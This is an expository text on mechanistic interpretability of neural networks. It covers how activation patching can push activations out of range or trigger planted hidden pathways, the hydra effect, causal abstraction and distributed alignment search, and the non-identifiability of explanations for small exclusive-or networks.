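In the two-number example, no sentence produces the activations (0, 1). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined how often interventions create activations outside a network's normal range. It compared normal and altered activations for three common methods, including distributed alignment search, and found a clear difference each time. A geometric argument suggests why. If the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The same problem arises for every shape except a box lined up with the axes.

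A patch that pushes activations outside their normal range is harmless if the next matrix maps the change to zero, because the change then cannot affect the answer. It is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on normal inputs of the relevant kind. In their example, four activations, h₁ to h₄, feed three units. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and, like the others, outputs 0 if the result is negative. The network classifies an input as A if the three outputs sum to a positive number. The patch adds the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations for class B inputs.

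| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the class to A. The first works only through unit 3, which no normal input activates, while the second works through unit 1, which normal A inputs also use. The outputs alone do not show this difference.

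Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. Activating unit 3 doesn't matter if the claim is only that the patch can change the class, but it does if the claim is about how the network normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues reduced such departures by adding a penalty that keeps patched activations close to the average of normal ones with the same feature values. In a model with seven billion parameters, a mild penalty did this without making the patches less successful. But a hidden pathway can still be active when activations are closer to normal, and they had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

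### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches worked through the wrong pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made it possible to tell by planting known pathways in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

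Each planted unit takes a reading from a later layer along some direction, and its activity is

max(0, reading − threshold),

where the threshold is slightly above the highest reading that any of the test prompts produces. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers to them stay the same. A patch can push the reading over the threshold, and the unit then pushes the model towards one of the answers. By switching the planted units off and repeating the patch, Liu and Chen could see whether the answer flipped back. If it did, the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

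They planted four kinds of pathway. One consisted of new units, another acted through a single existing neuron, and a third spread its effect over 64 neurons. All three produced unusual activity in individual neurons. The fourth spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only their combined activity was unusual.

Across 1,405,500 interventions, the distance between the patched activations and the nearest normal ones was a poor indicator of wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the pronoun task, distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to normal than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations was enough to trigger a planted pathway,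 whereas a genuine change of answer often took a larger one. Treating small distances as suspect would not be a reliable test either, because distance scored close to 0.5 on the verb task in both Pythia models.

Searching for the best direction made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with pathways of the three visible kinds, more than half of the effect came from the planted units in 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes on the pronoun task. On the verb task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The search keeps whatever direction changes the answer most effectively, whether or not it works through the model's own mechanism.

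In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty to the search for unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on visible pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent, and the search still changed the answer in 87 to 89 per cent of cases. But when they also barred the search from the directions that carried most of the genuine signal, at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes on that task relied on visible pathways.

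### Testing what happens after the patch

Liu and Chen also developed a test that does not require knowing where the hidden pathway is:

1. Record the range of each later neuron's activity in normal runs that give the same answer as the patched run.
2. Repeat the patched run, but hold each of those neurons within its recorded range.
3. Measure how much of the preference for the new answer disappears, and divide that by the size of a typical preference in normal runs.

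Suppose the model normally prefers one pronoun by 4 points and a patched run prefers "she" by 3. If holding the neurons within their normal ranges reduces that preference to 0.5, the score is (3 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.6. A patch whose effects stay within those ranges scores 0.

The table gives the lowest and highest scores across models and tasks for identifying patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. In the third method, Liu and Chen moved each later layer's activations towards combinations that occur in similar normal runs, instead of limiting neurons one by one.

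| Method | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways with every neuron in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest normal activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding each later neuron in its range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Restoring normal combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The good results for visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because the test checks for exactly the kind of activity that Liu and Chen planted. They call these cases a sanity check. The fourth kind of pathway is a harder test, and the results for it vary widely. For the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no method was reliably better than guessing.

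Researchers can run the test without a theory of how a model chooses a pronoun, but they need further interventions, a record of normal runs and the assumption that a wrong pathway will push neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen could see where that assumption fails only because they had planted the pathways themselves.

They then applied the test to unmodified models, counting a success as suspect if it scored above 1. For ordinary patching methods, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspect in any model and task. Barring the search from the strongest signal made little difference in Pythia-6.9B. Under the least strict bar, the search still changed the answer in 24 to 33 per cent of cases, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspect. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the barred directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' picture of spread-out information better than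 it fits a hidden pathway.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of its 71 on the pronoun task were suspect. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without planted pathways, they cannot confirm that the model never normally works this way.

In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that kept every neuron in range. GPT-2 and Pythia could therefore contain many pathways of the second kind despite their clean results.

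### Real causes that ablation misses

A failed intervention can also mislead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a seven-billion-parameter language model completes factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far the score falls when researchers ablate the layer, here by replacing its output with its output from another prompt, and let the later layers respond.

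For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. This was because later layers compensated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so ablating a layer that directly contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

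A real cause can seem to have no effect when a backup compensates for its removal. Suppose the output is y = x + b, where x normally equals the input u. The backup b is 0 as long as x = u, and otherwise equals u. In a normal run, y = u + 0 = u, and all of it comes from x. After an ablation sets x to 0, y = 0 + u = u, so the output has not changed.

This error can occur even when an intervention meets all of Woodward's conditions. The backup changes because x changed, so it lies on the path from the intervention through x to the output, which the fourth condition allows. The ablation correctly shows that x has no total effect. But it is a mistake to infer that x contributes nothing, because x is a direct cause in Woodward's sense, like the birth control pill whose two effects on thrombosis cancel. Seeing x's contribution requires changing x while holding the backup fixed.

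Unlike the geneticist in the backup-gene example, McGrath and colleagues did not have to suspect a backup in advance, because they could calculate every layer's direct effect and notice that the two measures disagreed. This required knowing that the layers' outputs add up to the final score, but not how the model recalls a fact. They could not explain why the model compensates. Dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, cannot be the reason, because the model's developers did not use it.

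Later layers also respond to earlier ones when nothing is damaged. Patrawala and colleagues found that when they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. Ablating a layer in such a model should also remove much of the correction, so the total effect will understate how much the layer added. These responses also complicate Liu and Chen's test, because holding some neurons in range may cause others to compensate.

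Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relates these cases to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it. If both hit at once, removing either rock alone would not have saved the bottle, so neither seems to be a cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first, hers is the cause and Billy's is only a backup, but the bottle would still have broken without hers. Backup parts in language models resemble the second case. They usually compensate only partially, so ablating the main part still has some effect, whereas ablating the backup may have no effect unless the main part is also ablated. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of fully redundant parts acting at the same time in a large language model. When several parts contribute to the same answer, their effects usually add up, and ablation can detect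 each of them.

Researchers can also miss part of a mechanism because they measure only the final answer. A previous study of how a small Pythia model continues numbered lists had found a feature that promotes the next number, but no features that fed into it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring that feature's activity instead of the final answer, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

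Ablating parts in combination can reveal redundancy, but as with the microprocessor, there are too many combinations to test them all. Mueller therefore also recommends the reverse experiment, activating a part when it would normally be inactive and seeing whether the behaviour appears. Researchers can find a backup this way without first finding the part it backs up. But a strong artificial activation may also set off a pathway that no ordinary input uses, so the experiment may identify a part that can produce the behaviour but doesn't do so on ordinary inputs.

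## Causal abstraction and the test of whether a network carries out an algorithm

Patching and ablation can show that part of a network affects its answer. Researchers often want to establish the stronger claim that the network reaches its answer by following a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a formal account of what that claim means and how to test it. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. The difficulty is deciding which interventions match. If researchers may match them however they like, then under fairly mild assumptions a network that performs a task passes the test for every algorithm that performs the same task.

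### Swapping a sum between two runs

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a network that correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose we hypothesize that the network first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The network's correct answers don't support this hypothesis over the alternative that it adds b and c first, because both methods give the same totals.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two. The researcher picks two inputs, say (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6), and takes these steps:

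1. Run the algorithm on (4, 5, 6) and record S, which is 9.
2. Run the algorithm on (1, 3, 5), where S would normally be 4, but replace it with 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
3. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activation that supposedly stands for S.
4. Run the network on (1, 3, 5), overwrite that activation with the recorded one, and see whether the output is 14.

The correct totals for the two inputs are 9 and 15. A network that outputs 14 has apparently added the first two numbers of one input to the third number of the other, as the hypothesis predicts.

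Now suppose that the network has two hidden units, one holding a and the other holding b + c. Swapping the first gives 4 + 8 = 12, swapping the second gives 1 + 11 = 12, and swapping both gives 15. The network adds correctly but never computes a + b, so no swap produces 14. Reinterpreting the units would not help, because the hidden layer does not retain enough information to recover S. The inputs (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 4) both put 1 and 8 in the hidden units, although a + b is 4 for the first input and 5 for the second.

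### The condition as an equation

Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. L(i) stands for all the values that the network computes under that intervention. Two translations connect the network to the algorithm: τ turns the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if

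τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

for every intervention i in an agreed set. In the addition example, i overwrites an activation with its value from the run on (4, 5, 6), and ω(i) sets S to 9. The equation requires that intervening on the network and translating the result give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where in the network each variable is. Researchers therefore often also require each variable to have its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they represent the variable "the first two inputs are equal", though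 neither does alone.

A trained network rarely matches an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often the two agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested).

This is the network's ordinary accuracy when both inputs in every pair are the same, and a stricter test when they differ. The network that adds b and c first has perfect accuracy, but if its b + c unit is taken to represent S, it agrees with the algorithm only when two sums happen to be equal.

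Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They note that engineers can trace every multiplication in a network, and so in one sense already know every causal fact about it, but lack a simpler account that people can understand and that is still faithful to those multiplications. The theory defines "faithful" and provides a common language for methods that had developed separately. Patching a single location, for example, amounts to testing an algorithm with three variables in a chain, from an input to an intermediate variable to an output. The paper describes causal tracing, ablation and several other methods in similar terms. This makes it easier to see what each method tests, but it does not settle which translations between network and algorithm a researcher may use.

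### Variables spread over several units

A network may hold a variable in a combination of units instead of in units of its own. Suppose the adding network computes S and c but stores them in two hidden units as

h₁ = 0.8S − 0.6c and h₂ = 0.6S + 0.8c,

and outputs 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + c. For (1, 3, 5), the hidden units are 0.2 and 6.4. For (4, 5, 6), they are 3.6 and 10.2. Swapping h₁ gives an output of 9.68 and swapping h₂ gives 14.32, so neither unit stands for S.

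The formulas for h₁ and h₂ describe a rotation, which a researcher can undo by computing S = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ and c = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. The researcher can then change S from 4 to 9, leave c at 5 and rotate back, which gives hidden units of 4.2 and 9.4. The network then outputs 0.84 + 13.16 = 14, as the hypothesis predicts. The function that recovers S and c from the hidden units is an alignment map.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others developed, finds one by training:

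1. Decide how many of the rotated numbers will stand for each variable.
2. Choose many pairs of inputs and work out what the algorithm outputs after each swap.
3. Make the matching swaps in the network, and adjust the rotation little by little until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Measure IIA on pairs that the training did not use.

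*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a variant, boundless distributed alignment search, that also learns how many numbers each variable needs.

The method succeeded on a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which they do if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers could not find these intermediate answers in separate groups of units in a trained network, but could find them after a rotation.

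### Any network and any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any one-to-one function from a layer's activations to an equally long list of new numbers. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

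1. One could, in principle, list all the possible inputs one by one, as one could with texts or digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activations in that layer would make the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
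5. The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers swaps of values taken from runs on real inputs, including swaps that use values from earlier swaps. These are the interventions researchers normally test.

The proof relies on the fact that the map can perform the algorithm's computation. In any network that adds three single-digit numbers and satisfies the assumptions, different inputs always produce different activations, so a map can replace each number in a layer with a code for the whole input. For the input (1, 3, 5), every new number is 135. If the first number stands for S and the second for c, a researcher can read S from the first code by adding its first two digits, and c from the second code by taking its last digit.

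A swap now puts 456 in the first place and leaves 135 in the second. No ordinary run produces two different codes, so the map is not yet defined for this combination and can send it to any activations not already in use. By the third assumption, some activations make the network output 14, so the map sends the combination to those, and the swap succeeds. If the hypothesis were instead that the network adds b and c first, the first code would stand for b + c and the second for a. The algorithm would then output 11 + 1 = 12, and a different map would send the same combination to activations that produce 12.

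The full proof repeats this construction for each layer. It works for any countable set of inputs, because there are enough real numbers to give each input its own code and enough spare activations to send each swap to a different one.

The assumptions exclude some networks. The network that keeps only a and b + c violates the second assumption, and no map can make it compute a + b. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, rounding aside, language models of the usual design almost certainly satisfy this assumption before training. They concede that the third may fail in some language models because those models cannot produce every possible word, though they think this is rare in practice.

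### Perfect scores for untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The first left the units as they were, the second was a rotation, and the third was a neural network that can also run in reverse.

Sutter and colleagues began with a small network that had learned to compare two pairs. IIA for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with the most flexible maps. Even before the network had learned anything, the most flexible map gave an IIA above 80 per cent. But one algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of map, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. They think their maps were too small, because the network seemed to hold the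 necessary information.

The next experiments used the Pythia language models and sentences like those used with GPT-2, in which someone gives something to one of two people. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Flexible maps nevertheless gave perfect scores for models of every size when their weights were still random. Such a model cannot complete the sentences correctly, so the map must have supplied most of what the algorithm needed. The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, so the results for these random models go beyond what it proves.

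The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The largest map, with eight layers, scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Smaller flexible maps reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance on the task. The score therefore depends on the complexity of the map as well as on the network, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade off the score against the map's complexity.

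An earlier version of this problem arose with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the answers itself, so its success does not show that the network uses the variable. Many researchers hoped that interventions would solve this problem, because they test what activations do as well as what they contain. But an interchange intervention with a flexible map also passes activations through a powerful trained model before returning them to the network, so the same problem can arise.

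### Putnam's argument about rocks

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar difficulty in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states by rules. Suppose the machine alternates between "green" and "red", and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, p₁ to p₄, as it warms in the sun. If we define "green" as "p₁ or p₃" and "red" as "p₂ or p₄", the rock goes from green to red to green to red, just as the machine does.

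One reply is that an implementation must also match the computation's counterfactuals, meaning what it would have done given different inputs. A traffic light with a pedestrian button would have changed at a different time if someone had pressed the button, but nothing in the description of the rock corresponds to the button. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Putnam's argument can be extended to counterfactuals if one can define the physical states however one likes. The philosopher David Chalmers further required that the system have separate parts whose causal relations match those among the parts of the computation.

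Geiger, Harding and Icard regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger argument of the same kind as Putnam's, though Sutter and colleagues do not discuss him. It meets the conditions Putnam's critics demanded, since the variables have separate places and every swap produces the right output. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects to Putnam that relabelling a wall's states after the fact does not make the wall respond differently to different inputs. This is a good objection for a wall, but not for a neural network, which does respond differently to different inputs.

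The theorem is also weaker than Putnam's claim. It does not apply to rocks, and it applies to a network only for a task that the network already performs. If someone carried out the swap in the addition example, the network really would output 14. An interventionist can accept this as a true causal claim about those activations, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that the network computes a + b when nobody is intervening.

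### Restricting the map to rotations

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The proof then fails, because a rotation transforms every combination of numbers in the same way. In the example with h₁ and h₂, once the researcher has chosen the rotation, an S of 9 and a c of 5 must become hidden units of 4.2 and 9.4, and the researcher cannot map that one combination to different values to get a better output.

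A restriction of this kind needs a reason, and one candidate is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information along directions in the space of activations. The hypothesis is plausible partly because each layer starts by computing weighted sums of activations, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. Information that only a complicated function could extract may be present but useless to the next layer.

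Some small networks encode variables non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and others trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The direction of the activations encoded which symbol had appeared, and their size encoded its position in the list. No rotation can separate the symbols in such a code. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no large pretrained language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers had mostly looked with linear methods, which are poorly suited to finding such a case.

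Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues found that a rotation's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the rotation may have learned part of the task. The earlier work on hidden pathways showed that a search over directions can also find one that the network does not normally use. The restriction to linear maps also does not make the map unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same network and algorithm may have several alignment maps.

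### Predicting what the network will do next

Geiger, Harding and Icard think that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of it, perhaps after applying an alignment map, and they are inclined to think that this condition is also sufficient. On an interventionist view, a good explanation lets people control a system, and even a strange map does that. They suggest that the theorem could therefore be good news, because it guarantees that people can control any suitable network in terms of concepts they understand.

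They admit that this conflicts with a common intuition and describe a small circuit to show why. The circuit answers the question about two pairs in a single step from all four inputs. It also records whether the first pair match, but never uses the record. After a suitable recoding, the algorithm that checks each pair separately is an abstraction of this circuit. But to change the algorithm's first variable, the researcher must change the record and also replace the rule by which the circuit computes its final answer. Most people would hesitate to say that the circuit compares the two pairs' results.

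They explain this hesitation by saying that people usually want an algorithm to predict behaviour they have not yet seen. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she does this by checking each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows, as long as she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, the algorithm did not describe her general ability, however well it fitted her answers about faces. A gerrymandered map gives no reason to expect success with arrows, because its builder chose each destination to fit the inputs already tested.

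The experiments offer some support for this view. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, IIA was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to find variables inside language models. Those variables helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on new versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

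Predicting results on new inputs is a better test than scoring well on familiar ones, but the researcher has to decide how new the inputs must be. The flexible maps generalised well to new sentences that used familiar names, so a researcher who tested only those sentences would have accepted the maps.

### Two inputs that always agree

A simple map can also give the wrong explanation if the inputs are too limited. Suppose a network receives two numbers, p and q, each 0 or 1. It copies p to a hidden unit, copies the hidden unit to the output and ignores q. Suppose the researcher uses only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

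The researcher now tests an algorithm that passes its one input to a middle variable and then to the output. The 
input is matched with q, the middle variable with the hidden unit and the output with the network's output. Every test succeeds. For the input (0, 0), for example, setting the middle variable to 1 changes the output to 1 in both the algorithm and the network. The algorithm is a valid abstraction on these inputs, but it represents q as the cause of the output even though the cause is p.

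The researcher intervened correctly on the hidden unit but erred by never intervening separately on p and q, which varied together as reliably as a barometer and a storm. The input (1, 0) reveals the error, because the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. Restricting the explanation to inputs where p = q would make its predictions correct, but it would still name the wrong cause.

A researcher can test p and q separately without a theory of how the network works, but must first suspect that the distinction matters, and there are endless distinctions of this kind in language. However many inputs the researcher tests, another network could behave identically on all of them and differently on an untested one.

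### Choosing the variables

A researcher must decide what the variables are before testing any causal claim about them. In the addition example, S has an exact definition. The meaning of "truthful" is much less clear in a claim that an attention head makes a language model truthful. An answer can be true but misleading, or false but sincerely hedged, and different definitions of truthfulness would count different answers as successes. The mathematics of causal abstraction takes the variables as given, so a test can show that a swap has the predicted effect on a variable called "truthful", but not that the variable measures truthfulness.

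Hernán makes the same point about obesity, and like total cholesterol, a vague variable may combine things with different effects. Methods that find variables automatically have this problem too, because their designers still choose the data, the similarity measure and the kind of structure to look for, and someone still has to examine and name the results. One remedy is to write down what each variable means, have people check a sample of cases against the description, and publish the checking procedure along with the code. Other researchers can then dispute the definition as well as the result.

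How researchers define a variable determines which question they are asking. Once the definition is precise enough that others would label the same cases in the same way, whether a swap changes the output is a matter of fact, so the results are not arbitrary.

### Which interventions the score averages over

IIA is an average, and its value depends on which interventions a researcher includes. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that every such score should state which inputs and which interventions it covers. If Z is 1 when the network and its simplified version disagree and 0 when they agree, the score is

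F = 1 − E[Z],

where the average E runs over inputs X from a stated distribution D and interventions I from a stated distribution Π.

An experiment on a network that recognises handwritten digits shows how much Π matters. Asiaee simplified a layer of 512 units to 256 in several ways, then swapped each remaining unit between two images with probability p. On average, about 26 units were swapped when p was 0.1 and 128 when p was 0.5.

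| How the layer was simplified | F when p = 0.1 | F when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units whose activations vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging units with a learned formula | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeping units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A researcher could truthfully report that the first simplification agrees with the original 99 per cent or 69 per cent of the time, but neither figure means much without the value of p.

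Asiaee also provides error margins that remain valid if a researcher watches the score as it accumulates and stops when it looks good, a practice that would make ordinary margins too optimistic. But precise estimates do not solve the problem that Sutter and colleagues raise, because with a flexible enough map, a randomly initialised model could earn a precisely estimated score of 100 per cent. Asiaee accepts this limit, and says that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not establish that the abstraction captures the right causal structure.

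### A theory of the mechanism or an assumption about encoding

The algorithm under test is already a candidate theory of the mechanism, so the test would be pointless if researchers had to know the mechanism first. They do need a reason to believe that the map only translates between the network and the algorithm, and doesn't perform the algorithm's computation itself. An assumption about encoding can provide that reason, and it is much weaker than a theory of the mechanism. A researcher can assume that a network encodes its variables linearly without assuming anything about what those variables are, how many there are, or in what order the network computes them.

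It is still an assumption about the inside of the network, and it goes beyond knowing that a swap changed only certain activations. It serves much the same purpose as Hodgkin and Huxley's knowledge of the feedback in the squid's nerve, which they needed only in order to change the right variable.

The assumption of linear encoding matters most when a search fails. In the small network that compared two pairs, rotations scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, but flexible maps scored well in both. If the network encodes its variables linearly, the intermediate answers are no longer available as separate variables by the third layer. Otherwise, they may still be there in a form that no rotation can isolate. The swaps alone are not enough to determine which is true. A high score with a rotation is easier to interpret, because a rotation has far less freedom than a flexible map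 to produce agreement by itself.

Researchers can also check directly how flexible a map is by repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly on the untrained copy, so its perfect score on the trained model is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. Rotations came close to a perfect score only after training. This comparison gives a reason to trust the rotation more than the eight-layer map, and it requires no theory of how the model chooses a name. It doesn't prove that the model encodes the order of the names linearly.

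## How many explanations survive in small networks

Even if an explanation passes every intervention researchers try, other explanations might pass too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a neural network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the agreed tests. In a large language model, researchers can try only a few candidates, so they seldom know how many others would have passed. In a very small network, they can try nearly all of them. When researchers did this for a network that computes exclusive-or, they found tens of thousands of explanations that passed. Researchers have made much more progress on networks that do modular addition, largely because they understand the mathematics of the task.

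### Every circuit for exclusive-or

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's units and connections. They counted a circuit as perfect if it still computed exclusive-or after they removed everything else, and they found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they then tried to interpret every unit as a logic gate that fitted its activations in ordinary runs, such as AND (both inputs are true) or OR (at least one is true). The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

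They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for alignments, which match its variables to units in the network. An alignment was perfect if every interchange intervention gave the output the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms on this network but found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual tests identify neither the algorithm nor its location in the network. The evidence supports this conclusion, but some of the competing explanations they counted are more troubling than others.

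### Interpretations that a swap rules out

The search for interpretations used only ordinary runs, which makes it a weaker test than swapping activations. An invented network shows the difference. Write A and B as 0 for false and 1 for true, and let

h₁ = A + B, h₂ = max(0, 3(A + B) − 2) and output = 2h₁ − h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
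| Both true | 2 | 4 | 0 |

h₁ could stand for OR, with values above 0.5 counting as true, and h₂ for AND, with values above 2 counting as true. The output is then "OR and not AND", which is exclusive-or. But h₁ could equally stand for AND, with a cut-off of 1.5, and h₂ for OR, with a cut-off of 0.5. Both interpretations fit every row of the table.

Copying h₁ = 2 from the run with both inputs true into the run with both false changes the output to 4, which counts as true if the cut-off for the output is 0.5. The first interpretation predicts this, because OR is now true and AND is false. The second predicts false, because AND is true and OR is false. Each unit can take three values, so there are nine combinations. The first interpretation is right about all nine, while the second is right only about the three that occur without copying.

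Swaps might therefore reject many of the 45,543 interpretations, but they did not narrow the explanations to one, because the 159 perfect alignments had already passed that test.

### One algorithm with two names

Méloux and colleagues examined a second network of the same size more thoroughly. They found 59 perfect circuits, which had 114,230 interpretations in total. They also tested 56 formulas for exclusive-or by swapping activations. Four formulas passed, and each could be placed in the network in two or four ways, for twelve alignments in total.

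The first two formulas that passed, "OR and not AND" and "not (AND or neither)", are the same statement in different words. Their alignments use the same units and differ only in which activations count as true. The other two formulas are related in the same way. Each has an extra step in which a unit in the second hidden layer already holds the answer, or its opposite, and the network then combines it with OR or "neither" again. If we ignore which activations are labelled true, two algorithms and six alignments remain.

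That is still more than one explanation, and the two algorithms differ on which units matter. But it is far fewer than 114,230, which suggests that swaps and a sensible rule about labels can eliminate many explanations. The two searches are not strictly comparable, since the second covered only a limited set of formulas.

### Larger networks and longer training

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers had two units each, the median network had 38 interpretations and 8 perfect alignments. With five units each, it had 910,000 interpretations and 3,700 alignments. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks in this experiment had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation.

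Changes to training did little to reduce the number of explanations. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the benefit stopped at about four gates. Training to a very small error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

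Méloux and colleagues could not search a realistic network completely, but they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. It is not known whether language models have as many rival explanations, but this result gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger networks.

Researchers can also choose between circuits by changing the units that each one leaves out. If a circuit explains the behaviour, changing those units should not affect it. But the result can depend on how large the change is. Suppose an excluded unit's activation normally stays between 0 and 1, and the network adds 0.01 times that activation to its output, so the unit never contributes more than 0.01 in an ordinary run. Setting its activation to 1,000 would add 10 to the output and overwhelm the circuit. The circuit would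 pass the test with ordinary values and fail with extreme ones, so researchers have to decide which changes an explanation must survive before they can use the test to choose between circuits.

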